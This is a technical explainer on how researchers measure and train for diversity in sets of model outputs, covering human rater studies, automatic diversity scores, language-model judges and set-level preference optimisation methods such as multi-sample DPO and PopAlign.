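The raters may still have been judging carefully. A rater who counts every kind of variety would prefer the flowers that differ in both species and colour to both the all-red flowers and the roses. The first choice matches the key, but the second doesn't, because those two sets are tied in the key. The same rater would call the roses and the all-red flowers a tie, since each set has one kind of variety, but the roses are the better set in the key. If the three comparisons were equally common, this sensible rater would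 score 33%. The low scores therefore show that the question was too vague to produce the intended answer, not that people are bad at seeing variety.

Even when people were told which aspect to judge, their accuracy fell from 82.5% to 53.3% as the sets grew from four images to eight. Asking them to count recovered most of the loss, probably because they could count within each set and compare the two numbers instead of relying on a general impression of sixteen images.

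Albuquerque and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.88 between raters' counts and their verdicts. This shows that raters did the task as intended, but it isn't independent evidence that the verdicts were right, because the instructions told raters to base their verdicts on the counts. In one case the count was arguably better than the key. All the raters found only three or four materials in a set of chairs that was supposed to be diverse, because several looked alike.

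After this pilot, Albuquerque and colleagues used the counting version to compare five image generators on 86 concept-aspect pairs, with eight images per set and five raters per comparison. Including the pilot, they collected 24,591 annotations from 20 people. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 came out as the most diverse. The researchers needed a fairly large number of concepts to tell the models apart. When they repeated the analysis with only 24 concepts, they could no longer distinguish Imagen 3 from the older Imagen 2.5.

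The method works best for aspects that people can see and count. Architectural style was harder to judge than colour, and Albuquerque and colleagues suspect that judgements of style depend on a rater's cultural background. They also left people out of their prompts. They propose using the same questions to measure demographic diversity, but counting the ethnicities in eight portraits is much more contestable than counting the colours of eight roses.

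### The same test with text

Tevet and Berant introduced this kind of test, in which researchers control how diverse a set is and check whether raters notice. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt that were as different as possible. The same workers then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times. Both sets vary in wording, but only the first varies in content. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one set with varied content includes "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a rephrased set contains five versions of "Not much".

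Other workers rated 200 such sets for each of three tasks, with ten ratings per set on a scale from 1 to 5. The best cut-off on these ratings correctly separated the two kinds of set 95% of the time for story endings, 89% for completions of a three-word prompt and 81% for replies to Reddit comments. Guessing would give 50%. The results were almost the same when workers rated diversity of content specifically, at 94%, 88% and 83%.

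Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with modern language models in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. Twenty-two people labelled 105 pairs of responses as the same or meaningfully different. Half the people read a definition of meaningful difference suited to the task, such as different views for a request for advice or different creative elements for a story. The other half judged only whether a user would see a meaningful difference. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90.

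These results are compatible with the image study, in which Albuquerque and colleagues deliberately made two kinds of variety compete and raters had no way to know which one counted. Tevet and Berant kept variety of wording high in every set, which left content as the obvious difference. In Jain and colleagues' study, the prompt usually made clear what mattered. For example, when a prompt asks for the name of a Spanish-speaking country, the variety that matters is in which country is named.

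Naming the aspect should therefore help most when responses differ in several ways and the prompt doesn't make clear which difference matters. Answers about a car ban can differ in tone, length, reasoning and position, and a rater could count a cheerful argument for the ban and a formal one as two viewpoints. Naming the aspect adds only a few words to the question, but someone has to decide what counts as variety, as with the list of attributes used to build balanced sets of pictures.

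### How far raters agree

Most real sets have no known right answer, so researchers check whether raters agree with one another. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* for a task where a model writes plausible sentences from a few given words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple". Five people with linguistic training looked at 70 pairs of four-sentence sets and chose the more diverse set in each.

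Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.45. Kappa corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. If raters choose each of two options equally often, chance agreement is 50%. A kappa of 0.45 would then mean that two randomly picked raters agree on 72.5% of the pairs, since (0.725 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.45.

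This also gives a rough idea of how many raters a developer needs. Suppose every pair has a right answer and raters make mistakes independently. Two raters who are each right about 84% of the time would agree 72.5% of the time. A majority of three such raters would be right about 93% of the time, and a majority of five about 97%. Set verdicts can therefore still be useful when agreement is moderate, provided the developer combines verdicts from several people. However, if raters disagree because they care about different kinds of variety, adding more raters only shows which kind is more popular.

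Other studies measured agreement with different statistics, so the numbers below are only roughly comparable. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in single ratings that comes from real differences between the items rated.

| Study | What raters did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque and colleagues | Compared sets of eight images after counting a named aspect | Alpha above 0.8 |
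| Jain and colleagues | Labelled two texts as the same or different | Alpha 0.67 |
| Zhang, Peng and Bollegala | Compared sets of four sentences | Kappa 0.45 |
| Park and colleagues | Rated sets of five outputs on four questions | Intraclass correlation 0.49 |

Raters agreed most when their instructions were most specific and the differences were easiest to see, although no study varied both the instructions and the type of output to see which mattered more. Agreement also varied with the kind of text. In Jain and colleagues' study, 99% of labels matched for factual questions, but only 74% for creative writing.

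In Park and colleagues' study, about half of the variation in a single rating was noise. Averaging five raters would raise the reliability to about 0.83 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

### What a verdict costs

A rater comparing two sets of five 200-word answers reads 2,000 words and gives one verdict. The rater would give five verdicts on the same ten answers if they were shown as ordinary pairs. At 250 words a minute, the reading alone takes eight minutes, so a majority vote among five raters takes 40 minutes of paid time for each pair of sets.

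Sets of images take far less time to judge than sets of long text answers. Raters in Albuquerque and colleagues' study took 32 seconds on average to count and compare two sets of eight images. If all 24,591 annotations had taken that long, the study would have needed about 219 hours of rating. For sets of 200-word answers, raters would need about 31,000 hours of reading to give as many verdicts as there are comparisons in the Community Alignment dataset.

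Rating responses in pairs cost more than rating whole sets, and was less accurate, when Tevet and Berant compared the two methods. For the pairwise method, they asked workers how similar the two responses in each pair were, then averaged the ratings across the set. Each pair cost $0.056 to rate, against $0.18 for a whole set, but a set of five contains ten pairs and a set of ten contains 45. With ten ratings for each of 200 sets of five, the pairs came to $1,120 and the whole-set ratings to $360. They had generated the responses at different temperatures, and whole-set ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with temperature, compared with 0.74 for the averaged pairs.

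It is less clear whether raters should score one set at a time or compare two. Albuquerque and colleagues chose comparisons because they considered a set hard to judge on its own. When Tevet and Berant asked workers which of two sets was more diverse, the workers picked the one generated at the higher temperature 88–90% of the time. But automatic measures also did better on comparisons than on single sets, so the task may have been easier, and Tevet and Berant drew no firm conclusion. An advantage of comparisons for training is that they fit the Bradley–Terry model directly.

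Researchers usually limit the time and effort required of annotators by keeping the material short. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) had four annotators compare sets of three outputs. It favoured prompts with shorter outputs because annotators found it hard to remember list-style answers in enough detail to judge how much the samples differed. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) used 18 prompts with four responses from each model, and included fewer summarisation prompts than other kinds to keep the time manageable. These choices are sensible, but they leave little evidence on how well people judge sets of long answers to contested questions, where variety of viewpoint matters most.

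Direct measurements of fatigue are also missing. In their pilot, Tevet and Berant found that people had difficulty judging sets of more than ten responses, and the drop in accuracy between four and eight images suggests that the difficulty can begin earlier. Wang and colleagues found that larger sets help training when labels are noisy, but larger sets can also make the labels noisier. For images, four responses with a named aspect or eight with a count are reasonable starting points, but for long texts four is probably already a lot.

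The order in which the sets are shown could also affect verdicts. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala asked GPT-4o to pick the more diverse of two sets, it chose the second in 87.0% of cases, even though the order was random. They then had it score each set separately, and its preferences matched the human raters' 80.6% of the time on average. They state that people don't have this problem, but they didn't test it. Sorokin and colleagues swapped their rows at random, which stops a preference for one position from favouring either model. Random swapping also lets researchers check for such a preference, because raters without one should pick each position about half the time.

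### When the dearer verdict is worth buying

Comparing five ordinary verdicts with one set verdict assumes that both contain some information about what the developer wants to know. If the answers in a set are equally good but too similar, ordinary verdicts contain no information about that problem, however many people give. A set verdict is then worth paying for unless a program can detect the similarity. A program can check whether a model always picks the same digit, but it may not recognise that two differently worded answers take the same position.

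A developer can also collect set judgments and ordinary comparisons from the same reading. After reading two sets of five answers, a rater could say which set covers more positions and then pick the best answer in each set. Each best answer beats four others, so the rater supplies eight ordinary comparisons as well as the judgment on variety. The eight overlap and are worth less than eight independent ones, but the set judgment adds little work beyond the reading that ordinary preference data would have needed anyway. However, the rater has more to keep in mind, and no study here measured how that affects accuracy.

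People don't have to judge every comparison used in training. Judging 1,000 is enough to check whether an automatic measure of diversity agrees with people before it scores the rest. With five raters per comparison, each taking eight minutes, this would take about 670 hours, which a large developer can afford. The raters still need to understand the material. Jain and colleagues left mathematical problem-solving out of their human study because their annotators weren't proficient enough in mathematics to judge it.

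## Scoring a set automatically

Reinforcement learning can need scores for tens of thousands of sets, and a person takes about eight minutes to compare two sets of long answers, so developers use programs and models instead of human judges. Most of these methods estimate how similar each pair of responses in a set is, then combine the estimates into one number.

Five short answers to the question about banning cars from a city centre will do as a running example:

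1. "Yes, because the air would be cleaner."
2. "Yes, because the air would be healthier."
3. "Ban them: people would breathe less pollution."
4. "No, because the shops would be emptier."
5. "Charge drivers a fee instead."

The first three support a ban for the same reason, the fourth opposes it, and the fifth proposes a compromise. Grouping them by stance gives clusters of 3, 1 and 1.

### Comparing words

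The simplest programs count shared words. One version divides the number of distinct words two answers share by the number of distinct words in the two answers combined, then subtracts the result from 1 to get a distance. The average distance over all pairs in the set is the mean pairwise distance.

Answers 1 and 4 take opposite sides, but they share four of their ten words, so their distance is 0.60. Answers 1 and 3 make the same argument but share only the word "would", so their distance is 0.92. The mean over all ten pairs is 0.82. If we replace answer 4 with "Absolutely, fumes harm lungs", the mean rises to 0.91, even though the set has lost its only argument against a ban.

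Two common measures, self-BLEU and distinct-n, are based on short runs of words instead of single words. Self-BLEU measures how much these runs overlap between responses, and distinct-n is the number of different runs divided by the total number of runs. Reordering a sentence creates new runs, so a paraphrase can count as variety under both measures.

### Comparing meanings

An embedding model converts texts into vectors (lists of numbers) that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose pairs of answers that take the same position have a similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs have 0.2. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the example set has three pairs at a distance of 0.1 and seven at 0.8, so the mean pairwise distance is 0.59.

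Real embeddings separate ideas less cleanly. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reports a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas. These responses share a topic and usually a length and style, which raises their similarity. A pair with the same idea has a higher similarity than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

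The average also doesn't show how a set is arranged. Five answers that all have a similarity of 0.41 to one another have the same mean distance as the example set, 0.59, although none is a near-copy of another.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. They tested 21 measures on collections whose diversity they controlled by varying the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, and how different the categories were. Several other measures ranked the collections by diversity more reliably than mean pairwise distance did. But each collection had 10,000 items, so the advice may not apply to sets of four or five responses.

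The choice of embedding model matters too. In the same benchmark, mean pairwise distance detected both the number of categories and their balance poorly with one embedding model, but detected balance well with another. A model trained to recognise writing style couldn't measure diversity of meaning.

### Counting clusters

Another approach is to sort the responses into clusters that each count as one answer. The distinct share is the number of clusters divided by the number of responses, which is 3/5 = 0.6 in the example. Clusters of 3, 1 and 1 score the same as clusters of 2, 2 and 1, so this measure doesn't reflect how evenly the responses are spread across clusters.

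The Simpson index takes balance into account. It is the chance that two random draws from the set, with the same response allowed twice, land in different clusters:

Simpson index = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Each p is one cluster's share of the responses. For five responses in clusters of 3, 1 and 1, the index is 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.56. For clusters of 2, 2 and 1, it is 0.64.

Both measures depend on where we draw the boundaries between clusters. If we treat the fee for drivers as a mild ban, the cluster sizes become 4 and 1, the distinct share falls to 0.4 and the Simpson index falls to 0.32. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* shows how much such decisions can matter with real outputs. It used a language model to label what each of 750 metaphors compared time to, and 80.5% of the responses used a river. The effective number of comparisons, meaning the number of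 equally common comparisons that would give the same entropy, was 6.23 with responses that offered several metaphors and 1.86 without them.

Fixed rules can sometimes sort the outputs in a set. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026) introduces five tasks where a program can check whether an output is valid and whether it repeats an earlier one. In the molecule design task, two valid molecules with the same core structure count as one result. Simple measures of variation did not reliably identify the models that found the most distinct useful results. Fixed rules take little compute and are consistent, but they can be crude. In this benchmark, software repairs that change the same functions count as one result, even if they fix the problem in different ways.

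No such rule exists for viewpoints or stories, so Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, trained a classifier. They count two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names therefore counts as a repeat. They labelled 1,100 pairs themselves and used 1,000 of them to train a small language model as the classifier. It agreed with their labels on 79% of the 100 pairs kept for testing.

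To build clusters, the program compares each new response with one random member of every existing cluster. The response joins the first cluster that matches, or starts a new one if none matches. The model's score is the number of clusters among ten responses. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 clusters and Claude 3 Opus averaged 2.04.

When a program sorts a whole set by comparing pairs, the chance of at least one error grows with each comparison. If the program takes the example answers in the order listed above, it needs five correct comparisons to sort them. At 79% accuracy, with independent errors, it would get all five right about 31% of the time. If the two minority answers come first, it needs nine correct comparisons, and the chance falls to 12%. Averaging over 1,100 prompts cancels out some of these errors, but the reward for a single set doesn't benefit from that averaging.

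The original classifier could read only 512 tokens, the word pieces that language models process. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* introduces a version, trained on the same labels, that can read 8,192 tokens and so can handle longer answers.

Counting clusters doesn't reward quality, so NoveltyBench also has a utility score. This score gives no credit for repeats and weights each new response by its quality and by the chance that the user is still reading. The benchmark assumes users go on to the next response 80% of the time. Of the 20 models tested, the small Llama-3.2-1B produced the most clusters, 6.74, but its utility was only 2.81 out of 10. Gemma-2-2b produced 5.66 clusters and had the highest utility, 4.63.

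### The determinant and the Vendi score

Two further measures use the whole table of similarities, with one row and one column per response and 1s on the diagonal. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant of this table is

1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s²

The determinant is 0.19 when s is 0.9 and 0.96 when s is 0.2. It equals the squared area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span, so it shrinks as the vectors align and the parallelogram flattens. With more responses, the area becomes a volume.

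An exact duplicate adds no new direction, so the volume is zero however varied the other responses are. With the similarities assumed above, four different positions plus an exact copy of one of them score 0, while five loose paraphrases of a single position score 0.00046. The determinant therefore ranks the less varied set higher. It also did poorly on real text in Su and colleagues' benchmark. When they varied how different the categories were, the correlation between the determinant's logarithm and the true order of the collections fell from 1.00 on simulated data to 0.24 on sentences from Wikipedia.

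Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that handles duplicates better. It divides the similarity table by the number of responses and finds the eigenvalues λ of the result, which show how the set's variation is divided among independent directions. They add up to 1, like probabilities. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ log λ )

If similarity is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters, the eigenvalues for the example are the cluster shares (0.6, 0.2 and 0.2) and two zeros, which gives a Vendi score of 2.59. The set is about as varied as one with 2.59 equally common and completely different answers. Doubling the number of such answers from four to eight doubles the Vendi score but raises the Simpson index only from 0.75 to 0.875.

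*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends this score to a family with an adjustable order. Lower orders give more weight to rare answers. In the example, order 0.5 gives 2.79, while order infinity depends only on the largest cluster and gives 1 / 0.6, or 1.67.

The table shows all the measures for four sets of five answers, again with a similarity of 0.9 within a position and 0.2 between positions.

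| Measure | One position | Clusters of 3, 1, 1 | Clusters of 2, 2, 1 | Five positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Distinct share | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Simpson index | 0 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Determinant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.74 |
| Vendi score | 1.48 | 2.98 | 3.24 | 4.67 |

The Vendi score can be well below the number of viewpoints in a set, so it shouldn't be read as a count. Five different positions score only 2.42 if each pair has a similarity of 0.7, which is typical of real responses to one prompt. The score can still rank sets correctly.

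### Language models as judges

A developer can also show the whole set to a language model and ask how diverse the responses are. The model can sort the responses into clusters, compare two sets, or rate one set on a scale.

*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses a judge that reads 32 solutions to a maths problem at once and rates their diversity from 0 to 10 in reasoning, formulas and overall approach. The set's score is the average of the three ratings. This is convenient, but a score of 6.3 doesn't show which solutions the judge considered the same, so a person can't easily check it. Clusters are easier to check because anyone can read two responses from the same cluster and see whether they match.

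*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) has its judge compare two sets. The judge is prompted to identify the distinct approaches in each set before choosing a winner, and to prefer a tie if the difference is mostly superficial. The prompt also lists differences that don't count as diversity, such as wording, variable names or extra explanation. Instructions to count first helped human raters of images, so they are worth trying with models. For the car ban, an equivalent list might rule out differences in tone and length.

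The order of the sets can largely determine the judge's verdict. In Zhang, Peng and Bollegala's test, GPT-4o preferred the second set 87% of the time. Developers often deal with this by running each comparison twice, with the sets swapped, and keeping only consistent verdicts. This would remove the bias but leave most pairs undecided. A set that wins both times must win once from each position, so with a preference this strong, at most 26% of pairs could have a consistent winner.

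Zhang, Peng and Bollegala instead used separate ratings, which GPT-4o gave on a scale from 1 to 5. In the prompt, they told it not to treat nonsense as diversity and included eight pairs of sets on which human annotators had agreed closely. They ran it five times per pair and averaged the ratings.

The wording of the prompt and the choice of judge can also change the ratings, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* notes in its review of earlier work. Judges tend to prefer text that resembles their own, which is a particular problem when a model rates outputs from its own family.

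### How well the scores match people

The 80.6% agreement between GPT-4o's separate ratings and the human annotators is close to the best one could expect. Under the earlier simple model of annotator error, each annotator is right about 84% of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with them only that often. Under the same model, GPT-4o was right on about 95% of pairs. But the test had only 70 pairs, all with well-written sentences, so its true accuracy could be noticeably lower.

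Zhang, Peng and Bollegala then used GPT-4o's ratings to test 12 automatic measures on much larger collections of four-sentence sets. The table shows how often some of these measures picked the same set as GPT-4o, for each model that wrote the sentences. Chamfer distance is the average distance from each response to its nearest neighbour.

| Measure | GPT-4-turbo | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
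| Self-BLEU, runs of three words | 48.4% | 50.7% | 52.7% |
| Distinct-n, runs of four words | 64.0% | 69.0% | 61.7% |
| Mean pairwise distance, embeddings | 76.9% | 80.0% | 71.9% |
| Chamfer distance, embeddings | 80.6% | 78.9% | 71.9% |
| Vendi score of order 0.5, embeddings | 80.7% | 80.8% | 73.2% |

Every embedding measure in the table beat both word measures. The choice of formula mattered a good deal among the word measures but changed the result by less than four points among the embedding measures. For small sets, mean pairwise distance therefore looks less bad than Su and colleagues' results suggest. The advantage of embeddings varied by task. When models had to explain why a statement made no sense, self-BLEU matched GPT-4o 77.3% of the time and the Vendi score matched it 77.4% of the time.

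Self-BLEU did poorly in large part because of badly written sets, which the researchers made by asking for nonsense or shuffling words. On GPT-4-turbo's well-written sets, self-BLEU matched the judge 73.5% of the time, but on the bad ones it did so only 27.6% of the time. Embeddings did better in these comparisons, but they did not account for quality either. The average pairwise distance between embeddings was 26.8 on the study's scale for ordinary sets and 42.0 for nonsense, so any of these measures needs a separate check on quality.

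Chamfer distance doesn't distinguish a set that states two positions twice each from a set with four versions of one position. In both sets, every answer has a near-copy, so the score is equally low.

These percentages measure agreement with GPT-4o, and agreement with people is probably lower. The researchers also dropped pairs of sets whose ratings differed by less than half a point, which removed the hardest cases. For images, Albuquerque and colleagues compared the Vendi score with human verdicts. With a suitable embedding, the score agreed with about 65% of the verdicts, and with 80% when the two image generators differed more.

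Many set scores also include the quality of each response, and automatic ratings of quality are weakest on the open-ended prompts where variety matters most. *Artificial Hivemind* collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 responses, and another 25 judgements for each of 500 pairs. It compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges. The correlations between human and model scores were substantially lower for responses of similar quality and for those on which people disagreed.

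Some of that drop is expected, because small errors can change the order of responses that are about equally good. The drop still matters for training, because a reward model that scores one of two equally good answers 0.1 higher can turn an even split between them into 88–12, as in the earlier calculation. A diversity measure would then have to counteract that error in the quality score.

### Checks before using a score as a reward

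A developer should test whether an automatic score agrees with people on sets that are already varied. Five copies of one answer are easy to tell from five different answers, but sets sampled from the same model during training usually differ less. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* that common measures of diversity in maths solutions became much less reliable once both sets contained several approaches. A suitable test would ask people to compare sets containing two positions with sets containing three, and would report these results separately from the easy cases.

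A second test uses paraphrases and needs no new human ratings. If we reword answer 2 in the example, a good measure's score should barely change, but if we replace the answer with a new position, the score should rise by clearly more than it does for any rewording. The word-overlap measure fails this test, since it gave a higher score when a paraphrase replaced the only opposing answer. The same test works for model judges, and developers can also reword the judge's instructions to check whether its verdicts stay the same.

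Computing time depends mainly on how often a model has to read each response. An embedding model reads each one once, and for small sets the arithmetic afterwards takes almost no time. A classifier that compares every pair needs 10 comparisons for a set of five, 28 for eight and 496 for 32. Sorting into clusters as NoveltyBench does takes between 7 and 28 comparisons for a set of eight, and the most varied sets need the most.

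A language-model judge that rates a set of five 200-word answers five times reads 5,000 words, plus its instructions. For 10,000 sets, that is 50 million words. A developer could reduce this by scoring every set with a measure that needs less compute and using the judge only on a random sample, as long as someone checks throughout training that the two still agree.

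## Training directly on preferred and rejected sets

Developers can train a model directly on pairs of sets labeled by which set is better, without first building a reward model. Wang and colleagues extended DPO to do this for language models and image generators, and Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method, PopAlign, for image generators. Both methods made outputs more varied. But both losses add up a separate score for each response, so the models can't have learned that mixed sets are better than uniform ones. The derivation shows a different source for the variety.

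### From two responses to two sets

Wang and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry formula but give the hidden score to a whole set. For a preferred set W and a rejected set L,

P(W beats L) = σ( r(W) − r(L) )

They then maximise the expected set reward minus the usual KL penalty. As in DPO, the best solution can be turned around to express the reward through the policy:

r(W) = β log[ π(W) / π_ref(W) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt

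Here π(W) is the probability that the model produces the whole set. If the model writes each response independently, this is the product of the members' probabilities, π(y₁) × π(y₂) × … × π(y_k). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the set's reward is a sum of log-ratios, where a response's log-ratio is log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]. Wang and colleagues divide the sum by k so that the size of the set doesn't affect the result. For multi-sample DPO, the quantity to minimise is

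−log σ( β × average log-ratio in W − β × average log-ratio in L )

With one response per set, this is ordinary DPO.

Responses that appear in both sets cancel out. If the preferred set of digits is 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and the rejected set is 7, 7, 7, 7, 2, the 2s cancel and so does one 7. Training then raises the probability of 1, 3 and 4 and lowers that of 7. Ordinary DPO might pair the preferred 7 with the rejected 2, which would make 7 more likely.

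Over many draws, though, ordinary DPO gets much the same information. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so one update on two sets of five equals the average of the 25 ordinary DPO updates, one for each pairing of a preferred and a rejected response. The two methods diverge later because ordinary DPO gives a pair less weight the better the policy already orders it, while the set version weights all the responses in a comparison equally.

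### Why the squared version is easier to estimate

The average log-ratio of five sampled responses is only an estimate of the average over everything their source would produce. Errors in that estimate don't cancel out in DPO's loss, because the loss is curved. Suppose the true gap between the two averages, after multiplying by β, is 0, but the estimate is +2 half the time and −2 the other half. The loss at the true gap is 0.69, but the average loss at the two estimates is 1.13.

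IPO, or Identity Preference Optimization, is a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss. It trains the gap in log-ratios towards a fixed target, 1/(2τ), where τ is a setting the developer chooses. Squaring also inflates noisy estimates, but by a known amount: the average of a squared estimate equals the true value squared plus the estimate's variance. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the variance:

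(average in W − average in L − 1/(2τ))² − s²_W / k − s²_L / k

where s² is the sample variance of the log-ratios within each set. If the true distance from the target is 0 and the estimates are +2 and −2, the squares average 4, the variance is also 4, and the difference is 0, as it should be. This works with any set of at least two responses. In a simulation, the corrected version had lower error for small sets, and the advantage disappeared as the sets grew. The logistic curve in DPO has no equally simple correction.

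The subtraction may also matter for variety. Ordinary IPO adds up squared errors over single pairs, so its expected loss penalises spread in the log-ratios among preferred responses, which the multi-sample version does not. But evening out a lopsided model requires that spread. If the reference model answers 7 in 60% of cases, making it uniform means lowering the probability of 7 and raising the probabilities of the other digits, so their log-ratios must differ.

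### PopAlign trains on one image at a time

Li and colleagues begin with the same set-level formula and product of probabilities. But image generators such as SDXL are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps, so computing the loss for two sets would mean processing every step of every image at once.

PopAlign avoids this with Jensen's inequality. For a curve that bends downwards, such as log σ, the value at an average is at least as high as the average of the values. The objective for a whole set is therefore at least as high as an average over single images and single denoising steps, and raising that average pushes up a lower bound on the original objective. (The published proof prints one inequality the wrong way round, but the bound holds.) The quantity to maximise for each sampled image is

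log σ( ± β′ × ( log-ratio − μ ) )

The sign is plus for images from a preferred set and minus for images from a rejected one. The constant β′ is proportional to β. The average log-ratio in the current batch, μ, takes the place of the opposing set.

At this point the loss treats each image separately. Each image inherits the preferred or rejected label of its set, and training makes the model more or less likely to generate it. For example, training raises the probability of a picture of a male doctor from a balanced set but lowers the probability of a nearly identical picture from an all-male set.

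### What a sum of scores cannot express

The following argument is a deduction from these formulas, not a result that either paper reports.

If a is the log-ratio of a picture of a man and b is that of a picture of a woman, then a set with one of each scores a + b, a set with two men scores 2a, and a set with two women scores 2b. The mixed set scores higher than both uniform sets only if b is greater than a and a is greater than b, which is impossible. So no model that samples its pictures independently can represent a preference for the mixed set over both uniform ones. Dividing each score by the size of the set makes no difference. The same contradiction arises in the method from *Multi-Preference Optimization*, where the strength of a set is also a sum over its members.

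Training on these verdicts can teach the model nothing, even though the verdicts are reasonable. If half the rejected sets are all men and the other half are all women, the loss is lowest when the log-ratios a and b are equal. Both probabilities have then changed by the same factor, so a model that drew women 6% of the time still does.

Fixed single-response scores have the same limit. The judgment is about the set, but the model can only store it as a score for each kind of response.

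### What balances the model instead

In practice the rejected sets are not symmetrical, because they usually come from the original model and so contain mostly men. The preferred sets are half women, so women are more common in the preferred sets than in the rejected ones, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. This signal is useful, but it only gives the direction of the change and does not make the model stop at an even split.

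Suppose the original model draws women 6% of the time, the preferred sets are exactly half women, and the rejected sets are random samples from the original model. The table shows how often the policy that minimises the DPO loss would draw women, for ordinary pairs and for sets of two.

| β | Ordinary pairs | Sets of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 94% |
| 1 | 50% | 99.97% |
| 0.5 | 94% | nearly 100% |
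| 0.1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With ordinary pairs, a woman beats a man in 94% of the comparisons that include one of each, and β determines how much the model's probabilities must change to account for that. Only one value of β produces an even split. Training on sets of two overshoots more easily because a mixed set is almost always compared with a set of two men, which makes the evidence for women look even more one-sided.

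*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this dependence more generally and characterises the best policies under DPO and IPO in terms of how the compared responses were sampled. Unlike DPO, IPO has a target gap, but that target need not correspond to an even split either.

Wang and colleagues used a β of 0.01 or 0.1 with DPO on text, far into the range where the table predicts overshooting. Their models didn't collapse onto the formerly rare outputs, likely in part because they stopped training early. They trained for 500 steps on random integers and 600 on fiction, which probably isn't long enough to reach the extreme policies that minimise the loss.

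In some experiments, Wang and colleagues also add a loss term that falls as the model gives the preferred responses higher probability. This term is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the preferred sets. On its own, it is lowest when the model's outputs match the mix in those sets, so it pulls the model towards an even split whatever β is.

They added the extra term for a different reason. Without it, the model tended to pick numbers outside the range it was given. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both become less likely and other outputs become more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of failure to the rejected responses, which dominate DPO's loss, and proposes limiting their influence.

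PopAlign has a similar problem with rejected images, and its results depend on where μ lies between the average log-ratios of the preferred and rejected images. Li and colleagues set it halfway. Moving it towards the rejected average pushed the model away from rejected images more strongly, and training diverged. Moving it towards the preferred average reduced bias further but also lowered image quality.

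A developer could also correct the balance by collecting new verdicts as the model changes. Suppose raters prefer mixed sets of two. If the model draws women 6% of the time, a mixed set will be compared with two men about 245 times as often as with two women. At 50%, the two comparisons are equally common and the push toward women disappears. At 70%, comparisons with two women are more common and the push reverses. A fixed dataset can't provide this correction, but collecting new verdicts requires someone to judge new sets in every round.

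### Random integers

In their simplest experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3-8B-Instruct to pick a random integer from a given range. They made about 3,000 pairs of sets, with numbers distributed uniformly in the preferred set and unevenly in the rejected set. The multi-sample methods used five numbers from each set. They then tested the models on 100 new prompts, some with much wider ranges than those in training. The winner on each prompt was the model whose distribution had higher entropy, and so was closer to uniform.

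| Comparison | Share of prompts won |
|---|---|
| Multi-sample DPO against DPO | 80% |
| Multi-sample IPO against IPO | 95% |
| DPO against supervised fine-tuning | 99% |
| IPO against supervised fine-tuning | 98% |
| Multi-sample DPO or IPO against supervised fine-tuning | 99% |

Averaging over sets clearly helped, but ordinary DPO and IPO already beat the fine-tuned baseline on almost every prompt, even though each of their comparisons involved only two numbers. This fits the deduction above that the information was in the composition of the preferred and rejected data, and training on single pairs drawn from the same data still conveys most of it. Win rates also don't measure how far apart two models are, because a model wins a prompt whether its distribution is slightly or much more uniform.

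IPO gained more, as we would expect if ordinary IPO's penalty on spread was holding it back. But the two gains aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues gave the extra likelihood term a weight of 0.1 in multi-sample IPO and only 0.001 in multi-sample DPO.

### Occupations and story genres

For images, Wang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, and 50 occupations, a fifth of which they kept for testing. Each preferred set had six portraits, one for each combination of two genders and three races, and the unmodified model generated each rejected set. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred portraits, then continued with either DPO or multi-sample DPO. The table gives the average Simpson index, the chance that two random draws fall into different categories.

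| Model | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| Then DPO | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| Then multi-sample DPO | 0.353 | 0.516 |
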